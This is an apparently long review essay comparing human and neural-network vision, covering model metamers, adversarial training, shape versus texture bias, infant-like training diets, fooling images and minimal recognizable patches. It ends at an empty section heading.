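Feather and colleagues began with five ordinary networks trained on ImageNet and 400 photographs, 25 from each of 16 categories such as "bear" and "truck". People saw a photograph or a metamer for 300 milliseconds, followed by a noise mask, then clicked one of 16 icons. About 20 people took part in each comparison, and nobody saw more than one version of the same photograph.

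People recognized most metamers from a network's early stages, but their accuracy fell at later stages and was close to chance by the last ones. The network used to produce the metamers still recognized them as accurately as the originals. Many late-stage metamers looked like noise, and people's answers to them followed no reliable pattern, so the images did not seem to resemble other objects either.

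Five networks trained on larger collections of pictures gave similar results. So did four self-supervised networks, which learn without labels, for instance by learning to respond similarly to different crops of the same picture. Training with labels therefore does not explain the mismatch. Training networks to rely less on texture also did not make their metamers easier for people to recognize.

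This method can localise the mismatch because each stage of these networks receives only the output of the one before. If f_k(x) is the activity at stage k and g is the next stage's calculation, then

$$f_k(x')=f_k(x)\;\Rightarrow\; f_{k+1}(x')=g\big(f_k(x')\big)=g\big(f_k(x)\big)=f_{k+1}(x)$$

Two images that match at one stage of a network also match at every later stage, so the set of images that match a photograph, called its metamers, can grow but not shrink with depth. If people recognize the metamers of a dog photograph from stage 3 but not from stage 5, then between those stages the network has stopped distinguishing the photograph from images in which people see no dog. In these networks, recognition declined over several stages, so the mismatch with human vision seems to build up gradually.

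### Changes that made metamers more recognizable

Adversarial training made metamers easier for people to recognize in every network that Feather and colleagues tried, but training on random perturbations of the same size did not. Even after adversarial training, people recognized late-stage metamers less well than photographs. The test probably made the networks seem more humanlike than they are, because people chose from 16 icons and can often pick the right one for a badly distorted image.

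Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues (2021) found a similar benefit with a more lenient test in *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?* They asked people whether a synthesised image looked more like the original photograph or the noise the synthesis started from. People chose the photograph at least 93% of the time for three adversarially trained ImageNet networks, but at most about 5% of the time for the ordinary versions of those networks.

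Adversarial robustness may not explain why people can recognize some networks' metamers. Across 26 networks, Feather and colleagues found a correlation of 0.73 between robustness and people's recognition of final-stage metamers, but most of it came from the gap between networks with and without adversarial training. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant.

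Two modified versions of AlexNet show more clearly that adversarial robustness and having metamers people can recognize are separate properties. One had the VOneBlock, the fixed model of V1, at its front. The other, LowpassAlexNet, blurred its internal maps before shrinking them. Networks often shrink these maps by keeping only some of the values, and without the blur, fine patterns turn into false coarse ones, an effect called aliasing. The two networks were about equally robust to adversarial perturbations, and both were more robust than ordinary AlexNet, but people recognized LowpassAlexNet's metamers much more often than those of the VOneBlock network.

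This result does not clearly favour a peripheral explanation, even though the eye also blurs images, because LowpassAlexNet blurs the signal inside the network as well as near its input. The benefit appeared mainly at intermediate stages, and the final stages hardly improved.

Nanda and colleagues also found that networks about equally robust to adversarial attack can differ in how often people can match their synthesised images to the originals. Their adversarially trained ResNet18 and VGG16 had accuracies of 51% and 48% on attacked CIFAR-10 photographs. When an image was synthesised to match an original for the network, people matched the two 96% of the time for ResNet18 and 39% of the time for VGG16.

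A network can be robust without having recognizable metamers, and vice versa. A robust network gives the same label to images that people cannot tell apart, while a network with recognizable metamers treats images as the same only if people would put them in the same category. Finding the stage where metamers become unrecognizable therefore does not show where adversarial errors begin.

### Whether the eye hides the object

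People might fail to recognize a metamer of a dog because the eye loses fine or faint patterns that the network can still use to recognize it. In that case, the network would not have discarded anything important.

Feather and colleagues tested part of this idea by penalizing sharp changes between neighbouring pixels during synthesis, which favours smoother images that people should see more easily. Metamers from ordinary AlexNet did become more recognizable, but less so than those from an adversarially trained network, and far less than photographs. The penalty also tended to worsen the match in network activity, so some of the improvement may have come from making poorer metamers.

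Other networks provide a better test because they have no eye that could lose the detail. Feather and colleagues found that other networks also generally failed to recognize late-stage metamers from an ordinary ResNet50. They recognized metamers more often when these came from adversarially trained networks or from the intermediate stages of LowpassAlexNet. Across 219 network stages, people's recognition of the metamers correlated strongly with recognition by other networks.

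Feather and colleagues conclude that each network has its own invariances, ignoring differences that matter both to people and to other networks trained for the same task. This makes the eye an unlikely main cause of the mismatch with people. Adversarial training seems to remove some of these invariances. Individual people might also have their own, but nobody can yet synthesise metamers for a particular brain to find out.

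If the invariances are specific to each network, an image that matches a photograph for several networks should be easier to recognize. Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*. They switched between four convolutional networks every ten steps of the synthesis, then showed the results to other networks. Those networks recognized about 42% of the late-stage metamers on average, compared with under 20% in most earlier experiments. Groups of self-attention networks did not show the same benefit, and the researchers did not test people, so the result supports the explanation only for convolutional networks and machine observers.

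Experiments on hearing also count against a peripheral explanation. Feather and colleagues made metamers for two speech-recognition networks whose fixed front end imitates the cochlea, the part of the inner ear that separates sound into frequencies. People could not recognize the words in metamers from late stages, so those stages discarded information that people need, even though the first stage was humanlike.

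### How the search affects the result

A photograph's set of metamers always includes the photograph itself and may include many images that look like it. Whether people recognize a metamer therefore depends partly on which one the search happens to find.

Nanda and colleagues showed how much the search method can matter by comparing three searches. The first only matched the network's activity, the second also favoured smooth, natural-looking images, and the third also pushed the image to look as different as possible from the photograph. They scored the results with LPIPS, an automatic measure of how different two pictures look. For an adversarially trained ResNet50, 51%, 46% and 14% of the images, respectively, looked closer to the photograph than to the starting noise. For an ordinary ResNet50, the figures were 0%, 16% and 0%.

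The 14% probably exaggerates the problem. The third search worked directly against LPIPS, which was also used to score the outcome. LPIPS was also a stricter test than human judgement. In the survey of images from the plain search, people chose the photograph 99.5% of the time for the same network. Still, a search that favours natural-looking images can hide a mismatch, and an adversarial search can find one in a network that otherwise does well.

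In *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025) searched instead for images that differ as much as possible from a reference at one stage, while the output unit for the object's category responds about as strongly as it does to the reference. They compared these "stretched" images with metamers made using Feather and colleagues' code. The table shows how often six ordinary networks chose the right one of 12 categories.

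| Images and the network that produced them | Pixels | Middle stage | Late stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metamers, ordinary ResNet50 | 99.9% | 93.9% | 31.0% |
| Stretched images, ordinary ResNet50 | 39.7% | 47.6% | 77.9% |
| Metamers, adversarially trained ResNet50 | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.4% |
| Stretched images, adversarially trained ResNet50 | 84.3% | 72.2% | 72.1% |

The metamers reproduce the earlier pattern, though the 31.0% figure may be unreliable. At the late stage, the ordinary network's metamers were an average distance of 357 from their originals, only slightly less than the 385 between two photographs of the same category. For the adversarially trained network, the corresponding distances were 8 and 239. Many of the ordinary network's late-stage metamers may therefore have been poor matches, the kind Feather and colleagues' checks were meant to exclude.

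For the ordinary network, images stretched at later stages were easier to recognize, and 25 people showed the same trend. This is consistent with the metamer results because the two methods examine different parts of the network. A late-stage metamer depends on everything the network has discarded between the pixels and that stage, while an image stretched at a late stage depends mainly on what the network discards afterwards. With both methods, the ordinary network's images were hardest to recognize when they depended on what most of the network's stages discard.

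People found the stretched images harder to recognize at later stages of the adversarially trained network, which suggests that part of its remaining mismatch with people lies close to the output. The stretched images came from a generator trained on natural pictures, so the mismatch is not limited to images that look like noise.

Noise-like metamers are unlike anything that networks or people normally have to recognize, so a mismatch on them may have little to do with disagreements about ordinary photographs. Feather and colleagues point out that networks often resemble people closely when tested with natural images. A single well-matched but unrecognizable metamer is enough to show that a network discards something people use. It is riskier to rank networks by how recognizable their metamers are, because the search may find peculiar images more easily in some networks than in others.

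### Stages of a network and stages of the brain

A mismatch late in a network need not correspond to a difference late in the human visual system. Researchers often pair a network stage with the brain area whose activity it predicts best. Feather and colleagues did this for 26 networks and macaque V1, V2, V4 and IT, using a set of tests called Brain-Score. After correcting for multiple tests, they found no significant correlation for any of the four areas between how well the paired stage predicted the area's activity and how well people recognized that stage's metamers. A stage can therefore predict IT well and still respond the same way to a photograph and to an image that looks like noise to people.

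The brain may also have no stage that discards information the way a network does. Feather and colleagues suggest that the brain might keep an object's identity and its pose as separate parts of one representation. A person could then ignore the pose when naming the object without losing it.

*Generating metamers of human scene understanding* (2026) reports an experiment in which people judged whether generated scenes were the same as the originals. The researchers also compared a network's responses to each generated scene and its original. The more similar these responses were, whether at early, middle or late layers, the more often people answered "same". But scenes that produce similar responses at one layer probably do so at the others, so the result cannot link people's judgments to one stage of the brain.

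Recordings from inferior temporal cortex (IT) could directly test whether a network stage corresponds to it. If it does, a photograph and its metamer from that stage should produce nearly the same activity in IT. If IT responds differently to the two, the network has by that stage discarded information that IT still carries.

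## Shape, texture and the effect of blurred early experience

People and networks also differ on pictures of ordinary objects, though less than on metamers. When an object's outline suggests one class and its surface texture suggests another, people classify it by its outline, while many networks classify it by its texture.

### A cat in elephant skin

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues, 2018) introduced the standard test. It used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to combine the shape of one class with the texture of a second. The best-known example is the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. Quanta Magazine's *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures* (2019) describes two others, a bear made of aluminium cans and an aeroplane filled with overlapping clock faces. Both "cat" and "elephant" are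 defensible answers for the first picture, so responses to these "cue-conflict" pictures show a preference for shape or texture rather than skill.

The preference is usually given as the shape bias:

$$\text{shape bias}=\frac{N_{shape}}{N_{shape}+N_{texture}}$$

Shape bias is the percentage of answers that name the class of the shape, out of all answers that name the class of either the shape or the texture. People had a shape bias of about 96%. The four ImageNet networks in the original test ranged from 17% for VGG-16 to 43% for AlexNet, with ResNet-50 at 22%.

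Poor eyesight at the moment of viewing cannot explain people's preference for shape. People correctly name the elephant skin when it fills a picture on its own, so both cues get through the eye and the preference must arise afterwards. Results from children support this. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision* (Lu, Thorat and colleagues, 2025) puts the average shape bias of four- to six-year-olds at 88%, slightly below that of adults. Children's contrast sensitivity is still maturing at that age, so if poor eyesight pushed people towards shape, they should follow shape more often than adults do.

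Geirhos and colleagues suspected that the networks' preference for texture came from their training images. Earlier work had shown that a network restricted to small patches of a photograph can still classify ImageNet images fairly well, so texture alone could in principle be enough for the task. If a network can reduce its loss by learning textures such as fur and feathers, training does little to make it learn outlines.

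To test this, they made a second version of ImageNet in which every photograph took on the style of a randomly chosen painting. The object's outline still predicted the label, but its surface no longer did. A ResNet-50 trained on the restyled pictures had a shape bias of 81%. It was also more accurate under many kinds of image distortion that were absent from its training. The architecture was unchanged and included no model of the eye, so changing the training pictures was enough to bring the network's shape bias most of the way to the human figure.

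Those first figures are out of date. In 2023 a Google team led by Mostafa Dehghani reported a shape bias of 87%, about the same as a young child's, for ViT-22B, a self-attention network with 22 billion weights.

### What the shape bias leaves out

A network can score well on shape bias and still be bad at recognizing shapes, because the score leaves out pictures where the network follows neither shape nor texture. A network that follows the shape in 60 pictures out of 100, the texture in 20 and neither in 20 has a shape bias of 75%. One that follows the shape in 9, the texture in 1 and neither in 90 recognizes far fewer shapes, but its shape bias is 90%.

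Conversely, a network may represent shape well and still give texture more weight when the two conflict. Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck (2016), in *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity*, found that networks trained only on ordinary photographs became very sensitive to small changes in shape and predicted human shape judgments that earlier models had mostly failed to predict. *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* reached a much more negative conclusion about VGG-19, which it tested on 40 silhouettes, each covered with the surface of a different object. The label matching the shape ranked first for only 5 of them, and its average rank among the network's outputs was 209. The network relied more on shape for artefacts and rigid objects, and more on texture for animals.

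These two results are compatible given Firestone's distinction between competence and performance. Kubilius and colleagues examined what the network's internal responses distinguish, whereas the silhouette test measured what its final answer depends on.

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) disputes the original finding. It argues that forcing two cues to conflict is a poor way to measure reliance on either, and instead suppresses one cue at a time to see how much accuracy falls. By that measure, convolutional networks depend mainly on local shape, such as the contours of small parts, rather than texture. Models trained on everyday photographs, satellite images and medical scans also rely on different cues, which again suggests that the training material matters a great deal.

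If networks use local shape, a more telling test is whether they can put the parts together. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) tests this with pairs of pictures made from the same patches, arranged to show a different object in each. Because the local textures are the same in both, a network can name both objects only by using the arrangement. A control network that responds only to small regions stayed at chance, so the seams between patches did not reveal the answer.

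Scores on the anagram test varied widely across the 86 models. The best were large self-attention networks trained without labels or on pictures with captions, such as DINOv2 and SigLIP2. So at least some networks can use the arrangement of an object's parts. A model's score also predicted how well it withstood noise.

### Silhouettes and more than 200 networks

The broadest recent comparison with people is still unfavourable to the networks. Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and their colleagues at New York University published it in *iScience* on September 17, 2026. They altered 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories and showed them to people and to more than 200 networks of many designs. According to Voss (2026), in *200 AI Models Share One Surprising Blind Spot*, the objects included cats, butterflies, cars and corn on the cob, and the aim was to vary overall shape, internal parts and texture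 separately.

Südostschweiz's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026), a Swiss newspaper report on the study, describes three of the alterations:

- Solid black silhouettes kept the outline and removed everything inside it.
- Patches of texture, such as fur, kept the surface and removed the outline.
- Pictures filled with rows of many small copies kept the internal details but destroyed the large outline.

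No network reproduced the human pattern of results across all the conditions. The networks did worse than the people whenever the silhouette was the only clue. According to the German magazine Spektrum, the networks sometimes mistook altered pictures for crossword puzzles. "Crossword puzzle" is one of ImageNet's labels, but few people would give that answer for a picture of a cat.

The silhouette result helps locate the difference because a large black figure on a plain background has hardly any detail for the eye to lose, so people and networks receive more similar input than they do with photographs. If networks did well on photographs only by using detail that people cannot see, we might expect the two to perform more alike on silhouettes. They still do not perform equally well, so the remaining difference lies in how each processes a clearly visible outline.

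The networks may still represent shape. Photographs rarely contain flat black objects, whereas people have grown up with shadows, road signs and picture books. Silhouettes also leave out much of what conveys shape in ordinary life. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (2026) points out that internal contours, shading and attached shadows convey shape too, especially when we see an object from an unusual angle.

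Voss presents the gap as structural rather than a matter of data or scale, but also gives a different explanation as the leading hypothesis, that training on large sets of photographs teaches networks to depend on texture. A failure shared by 200 networks cannot show which explanation is right, because the networks also share much of their training, which used still, sharp photographs at full contrast from the start.

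### Starting with poor eyesight

Human learning begins very differently, because newborns have poor acuity and weak colour vision and need high contrast to see a pattern at all. Each of these improves over months or years. If this early period teaches people to rely on outlines, the limits of early vision could affect how they see long after their vision has improved.

Lukas Vogelsang and colleagues proposed something like this in 2018 to explain why many children born with cataracts have lasting trouble, even after surgery, with judgments that depend on the arrangement of a face's features. The usual explanation is that they missed a critical period. Vogelsang and colleagues pointed out that the children also miss the blurry phase, because their eyes are already fairly mature when they first see.

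They tested the idea by training a convolutional network to recognize faces on sharp pictures, on blurred pictures, or on one kind followed by the other. The network trained on blurred and then sharp pictures developed filters that drew on larger areas of the image, and it recognized faces well across a wide range of blur. The experiment used faces rather than cue-conflict pictures, so it supports the general idea but does not show that early blur produces a shape bias.

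Hojin Jang and Frank Tong used a simpler schedule in 2024. They trained networks on a mixture of clear and blurred pictures throughout, reasoning that adults see blur all the time, both away from the point of gaze and wherever the eye is out of focus. The blur-trained networks became more sensitive to shape and more robust to several kinds of visual noise. They also predicted the brain's responses to objects better than ordinary networks did. The training followed no developmental order, which suggests that some of the benefit comes from seeing blurred pictures, regardless of when they are seen.

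Lu and colleagues went further than either. They collected decades of measurements of human vision from birth to the age of 25 and turned them into a schedule that they call a developmental visual diet. Each picture passes through three changes before it reaches the network:

1. A Gaussian blur imitates the acuity of the simulated age.
2. A threshold on the picture's spatial-frequency components imitates contrast sensitivity. The threshold starts high, which removes the faint components, and comes down with age.
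3. A reduction in colour imitates immature colour vision.

One setting determines how many months of life each epoch (one pass through the training pictures) represents. Two others determine the starting contrast threshold and how quickly it falls. In the version Lu and colleagues studied most closely, each epoch represented two months, so 150 epochs covered the first 25 years of life.

With ordinary training on ecoset, a ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 34% and named 63.0% of photographs correctly. One version of the diet raised the shape bias to 70% and accuracy to 65.0%. A balanced version raised the shape bias to 83% but lost about four points of accuracy. The version that favoured shape most reached a shape bias of 90%, which is within the human range. The gains also appeared in eight other architectures, both convolutional and self-attention-based, and in networks trained without labels.

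These settings were only partly based on infants. Lu and colleagues tried many combinations on a smaller set of pictures and picked three that struck different balances between accuracy and shape bias, so the match to human shape bias is partly a result of that choice. A strong shape bias appeared at a simulated age of about 20 months, close to the age at which children show one, but this match also calls for caution because the number of months per epoch was adjustable.

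IllusionBench is a harder test because it was not used to choose the settings. It contains 6,874 pictures of scenes whose elements are arranged to form one of 16 abstract shapes. The table shows how often each model's answer matched the hidden shape.

| Model | Answers that matched the hidden shape |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 8.7% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 12.5% |
| ResNet-50 trained on restyled pictures | 14.3% |
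| ChatGPT-4o | 15.2% |
| ResNet-50, diet set to favour accuracy | 16.4% |
| ViT-L, the best self-attention classifier | 17.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 21.2% |
| ResNet-50, diet set to favour shape | 36.2% |

The diet also helps on this task, and the network trained on it is tiny beside the three chatbots. Much stronger models have since replaced those chatbots, so their scores are weak evidence about the best systems of late 2026. The restyled-picture network is a more informative comparison, because it has one of the higher shape biases on the cue-conflict test but rarely finds a shape spread across a scene. Preferring a cat's outline to its skin is evidently a different ability from seeing that a row of houses and trees forms a larger figure. A score of 36.2% is still low for a task that Lu and colleagues describe as effortless for people.

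They also report that the diet made networks more resistant to image corruptions and adversarial attacks than training on sharp pictures did. Shao and colleagues similarly found that training on a mixture of blurs made networks moderately harder to fool. *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes* (2025) describes a related schedule for networks that learn from videos without labels. It combines maturing colour, maturing acuity and smoothly changing scenes, each of which improved robustness to corruptions on its own.

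### Contrast matters more than blur

Most earlier work had focused on blur. To see which part of the visual diet was responsible, Lu and colleagues trained separate networks in which only some aspects of vision matured, while the rest stayed at the adult level.

| What matured during training | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 34% |
| Acuity | 41% |
| Acuity and colour | 44% |
| Contrast sensitivity | 73% |
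| All three | 85% |

Each figure comes from a single training run, so the small gain from acuity may not be real. In another analysis, the ordinary network's shape bias averaged about 43% over training. The gain from contrast is far too large to dismiss on these grounds.

Their explanation is that the strong components of a picture carry the overall structure of an object, while the faint ones carry mostly texture. Blur removes all the fine detail, including the crisp edge of a black cat against snow, but leaves coarse texture. A contrast threshold removes only the faint components, so what remains is closer to an outline.

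The order of experience also mattered. In a control experiment, a network that received the same levels of acuity, contrast and colour in shuffled order ended up with a markedly lower shape bias than the network that received them chronologically. Mixing clear and degraded images therefore does not explain the whole effect, though Jang and Tong found that it can help somewhat.

### Where a difference sits and what caused it

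Lu and colleagues tested all of their networks, regardless of training, on the same sharp images. The test input was unfiltered, so the differences between the networks had to be in their learned weights. This comparison, which most studies of simulated retinas lack, shows that degraded input during learning can have a lasting effect even when later input is not degraded.

Calling a difference peripheral or central can therefore describe either where it is now or what caused it. For colour metamers, the cones are both the location and the cause. If a person learned to rely on outlines because early vision passed on little else, the difference is now central but its cause was peripheral. Giving that person perfect optics in adulthood would not change the preference for outlines, just as the networks kept theirs when the pictures became sharp.

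It is much less certain that the eye causes the human preference for shape. The diet is based on psychophysics, the measurement of what people can detect, and an infant may fail to detect a pattern because of losses anywhere between the cornea and the response. In adults, Geisler attributed the loss of fine detail to the optics and receptors, but most of the overall loss of contrast to the neural stages after them. If infants are similar, acuity is the part of the diet that most clearly belongs to the eye, but it had little effect on shape bias. Contrast sensitivity had the largest effect, and its limits might lie in the retina, in V1 or beyond. Repeating Geisler's calculation for infant eyes would show how much of the diet is peripheral.

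A network also cannot distinguish a limit of the eye from any other change to its training images. Lu and colleagues have shown that a training schedule resembling infant vision is sufficient to produce a strong shape bias in a network, but evidence from children is needed to determine whether they acquire theirs in the same way.

The children treated for cataracts are the nearest thing to an experiment. Whether their difficulty with faces comes from missing a critical period or a blurry phase, the original fault was in the lens and the lasting effect is in the brain, so a peripheral cause can have a central effect in people. Their cases cannot show that normal infant blur is beneficial, because a dense cataract removes nearly all patterned vision, not only fine detail. Giving these children the cue-conflict test would help a little. If they followed shape as often as other children of the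 same age, an early blurry phase could hardly be necessary for the human preference for shape.

### Training data and architecture

Besides degraded early input, training on restyled pictures also gets a network to use shape, because it makes texture useless. Training on very large amounts of data seems to have the same effect. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* tested how well 50 people and more than 1,000 models recognized objects whose outlines had been broken into disconnected fragments. People stayed highly accurate, while most models were close to chance. The models that came nearest to people had trained on about five billion pictures.

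The kind of data matters as well as the amount:

- Lee, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient task generalization and humanlike face perception*, found that networks tuned on photographs of faces could barely recognize faces from their geometry alone. Networks tuned on textureless faces had no such trouble in the other direction.
- Networks that learn from several views of a scene, together with information about how the viewer moved, match human accuracy at perceiving three-dimensional shape, according to bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa (2026), in *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning*.
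- Farahat, Effenberger and Vinck (2023) showed that convolutional networks can use fairly long-range relations between an object's parts, but that how far they do so depends heavily on the dataset.

Some gaps in machine vision may also come from training captions. *Blindspots in AI vision revealed in study* (University of Auckland, 2026) describes vision-language models that can name real objects but have trouble with seemingly simpler tasks, such as identifying geometric shapes. The researcher Katherine Storrs suggests that the models' training captions name plenty of objects but seldom describe the size, shape and position of lines.

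Lee and colleagues' result best matches the infant visual diet. In both cases, the learner first sees objects with most of their texture missing, has to rely on their form, and keeps doing so when the texture returns. The infant diet could therefore be one instance of a more general rule about training data, and the immature visual system would simply be what filters the data in infants.

Scale is unlikely to explain how humans develop a shape bias. No child sees five billion captioned pictures, and the diet brought a network's shape bias to 94% with only 280,000 pictures. But children also see moving scenes and changing viewpoints, and they handle the things they look at. Infants have these experiences while their vision is blurry, so we can't tell from a high shape bias at age four which factor produced it.

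Without any change to its architecture, a ResNet-50's shape bias rises from 22% to 81% with restyled pictures and from 34% to 90% with the developmental diet. Kayyam (2026), in *CNNs Don't See Shape*, argues that texture bias is rooted in the design of purely feedforward convolutional networks, and that more data or altered pictures will not fix it. As a claim about shape bias, this is hard to maintain given the ResNet-50 results.

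The claim is better supported when it concerns combining parts into a whole. The control network in the anagram test could not succeed with any training, because it never compares distant regions. Self-attention networks, which do, scored best, but they had also learned from far more pictures, so their lead cannot be attributed to architecture alone. The balanced diet raised shape bias in every architecture that Lu and colleagues tried, but those networks have not yet been tested on the anagrams, where a limit set by the architecture would be easier to see.

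## Nonsense images, matched tasks and same–different judgments

Besides silhouettes, people and networks differ on meaningless patterns, small patches of photographs and pairs of simple shapes. All are easy to see, so the limits of the eye probably don't explain the differences. But people and networks may also differ in the answers they can give, in whether the pictures suit them, and in what they learned before the test.

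### Patterns that networks name with confidence

In 2015 Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune used an evolutionary algorithm to make patterns that fool AlexNet. The algorithm repeatedly makes random changes to an image and keeps those that raise the network's confidence in a chosen label. Some of the resulting images look like stripes or coloured blobs and others like television static, but AlexNet classified them with high confidence as bagels, pinwheels or robins. The researchers described such images as "totally unrecognizable to human eyes".

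In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) gave people labels to choose from, because a network also has to choose from its list of labels. They ran eight online experiments with about 1,800 people. In most of the experiments, people had to guess what a machine had called each picture.

The table gives Zhou and Firestone's figures for how many people agreed with the network more often than chance, and the average share of pictures on which people agreed with the network. Most of these averages come from a reanalysis by Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020).

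| Pictures and choice | People above chance | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 patterns: network's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Same patterns: network's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Same patterns: all 48 labels | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Same patterns: all 48 labels, but asked "What is this?" | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Static: which of 8 images matches a label | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
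| Altered handwritten digits: which other digit | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a small altered patch in one corner: two labels | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
| Three-dimensional objects with an altered surface: two labels | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

Most people did better than chance, but often not by much. With 48 patterns and 48 labels, someone who guesses will match the network once on average. Zhou and Firestone counted anyone with two or more matches as above chance, along with half of those who had exactly one. The probability of k matches by guessing is

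$$P(k)=\binom{48}{k}\left(\frac{1}{48}\right)^{k}\left(\frac{47}{48}\right)^{48-k}$$

which gives 37.2% for one match and 26.4% for two or more. By this count, 45% of blindfolded people would agree with the network. The real figures of 88% and 90% are far higher, so the agreement is not an accident. But none of the 335 people in those two experiments agreed with the network on even half of the patterns.

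Firestone reviewed the paper by Dujmović and colleagues, and the journal published his comments. He defended the original count by comparing it to a test of a diet. If 95% of people lose some weight on a diet, it can't be totally ineffective, even if they lose very little. He and Zhou had only wanted to show that the images were not "totally unrecognizable", and both analyses support that. The average is more informative about whether people and networks see alike, and with 48 labels people disagreed with the network on nine in ten patterns.

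### How the labels and pictures affect agreement

Dujmović and colleagues also ran five new experiments. The network classified one pattern, which contains a bright orange curve, as a volcano. If the other labels are random, people can often pick "volcano" just because volcanoes are orange. So the researchers offered "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp" instead, which fit the curve about as well. Across ten patterns, people chose the network's label 49.8% of the time when the alternatives were random and 28.5% when they fit about as well. Guessing would give 25%. The network was more than 99% confident in its label, although it had 999 alternatives.

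Zhou and Firestone tried to make the choice harder by offering the network's second-ranked label as the alternative to its first, and people still preferred the first. But a network that is over 99% confident in one label assigns almost no probability to the rest, so its second-ranked label need not be the alternative people find most plausible.

The choice of picture mattered just as much. Nguyen and colleagues had made five patterns for each label, and Dujmović and colleagues asked 100 people which of the five looked most and least like the named object. The network was equally confident about both. When other people chose among four labels, they agreed with the network well above chance on the patterns rated most like the object and significantly below chance on those rated least like it. If the network had learned something close to the human idea of a penguin, every pattern it confidently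 labels a penguin should look at least slightly like one.

In another experiment, people chose among ten labels, so chance agreement was 10%. They agreed with the network on 26% of the patterns made for ImageNet networks, but on close to 10% of those made for networks that classify handwritten digits. Dujmović and colleagues then made their own static-like images for AlexNet and ResNet-18 and asked people which of three images matched a label. People performed at chance overall, and no image produced agreement significantly above chance.

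Patterns made for one network might also be unrecognisable to another, as the journal's reviewers pointed out. In that case, people's chance performance would be weak evidence about human vision in particular. The fifth experiment partly addresses this objection by using 20 patterns that at least nine out of ten networks labelled in the same way. When the alternatives shared features with the pattern, people still agreed with the networks slightly less often than if they had guessed. However, all ten networks had learned ImageNet's categories, so they may agree because of their shared training.

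Zhou and Firestone think that networks' responses to nonsense images seem strange largely because the networks are forced to choose a label. A person can say that a cloud looks like a dog without thinking that it is one, but a classifier has no way to express the difference. This explains why a network gives a nonsense pattern some label, but it doesn't fully explain the network's confidence. If no label fit better than the others, the network could give each of the 1,000 labels a probability of 0.1%. Firestone suggests that the confidence may mean only that one label fits better than the rest. But people given competing labels did not find the network's choice clearly better, so even on that reading, people and networks judge resemblance differently.

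The algorithm also tailored the patterns to the network by keeping whatever raised the network's confidence. Nobody can run the same search on a person's visual system for thousands of steps. Perhaps there are patterns that would look exactly like a volcano to people and like nothing to AlexNet. The experiments therefore show that people do not share the network's particular mistakes, but they do not rule out that people would make similar mistakes of their own.

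### Whether poor acuity could explain the disagreement

Zhou and Firestone doubt that anyone could see a gibbon in the altered panda image, given the limits of the eye and early vision. Dujmović and colleagues reply that acuity cannot be the main reason people and networks disagree about adversarial images in general. They point out that one algorithm produced both patterns that people could match to the network's label and patterns they could not, and it would be odd if the network relied on detail people cannot see only in the second group.

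That argument is suggestive but not conclusive, because the same search could find a coarse pattern on one run and a fine one on another. Their other argument is stronger. Some attacks only change an object's colour or turn it to an unusual angle, and people can see these changes. Firestone gives the example of an overturned school bus on a wintry road, which a network classified as a snowplow. The eye's loss of fine detail would not explain why people still see a bus.

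### The smallest patch that people can recognize

*Atoms of recognition in human and computer vision* (Ullman, Assif and colleagues, 2016) compared people and networks on pictures that contained barely enough information to identify an object. The researchers repeatedly cropped a photograph or lowered its resolution until more than half of the people tested could no longer name the object. People might recognize an aeroplane, for example, from a patch showing its cockpit and a wheel, but not from a slightly smaller patch.

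The "recognition gap" measures how abruptly recognition fails:

$$\text{gap}=P(\text{correct}\mid\text{smallest recognizable patch})-P(\text{correct}\mid\text{slightly reduced patch})$$

If 90% of people recognize one patch and 20% recognize the reduced version, the gap is 0.7. The average gap was 0.71 for people and 0.14 for the computer models, which lost accuracy gradually. Ullman and colleagues concluded that human vision uses features critical for recognition that the models lacked.

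But both systems had seen patches selected for people. In *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) repeated the search, replacing the people with BagNet-33, a network that identifies objects from regions 33 pixels wide. At each step they kept the reduced patch that the network recognized best, and they stopped when every further reduction lowered its probability for the correct label below 0.5. On the photographs that Ullman and colleagues had used, the network's average gap was 0.99. For a picture of glasses, the probability fell from 0.9999 to 0.0002 in one step.

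This search, like the one with people, guarantees some drop because it stops where recognition starts to fail, but it does not guarantee a large one. I would not conclude that the network is more sensitive than people, because the two gaps measure different things. The human figure is the share of a group that recognizes a patch, and members of the group may fail at slightly different patches. The network's figure is the probability that a single system assigns to a label.

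People and networks still need different patches. Funke and colleagues describe another study by Srivastava and colleagues, in which a network had a moderately large gap on patches selected for machines, while people had a small one. So once the task was matched, the claim that only people depend on precise features no longer held, but people and networks still differed in which features they depend on.

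Firestone considers this remaining difference fairly minor, but it is probably central in origin. People can see the cockpit and wheel, and the network receives them in its input, so the two must differ in what they have learned to take from them. In *A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks*, Farahat and colleagues also searched for the smallest patches networks could recognize. Their results suggest that networks, even those trained on sketches, need mostly local features, which cover at most about 4–5% of the picture.

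### Eye movements and minimal patches

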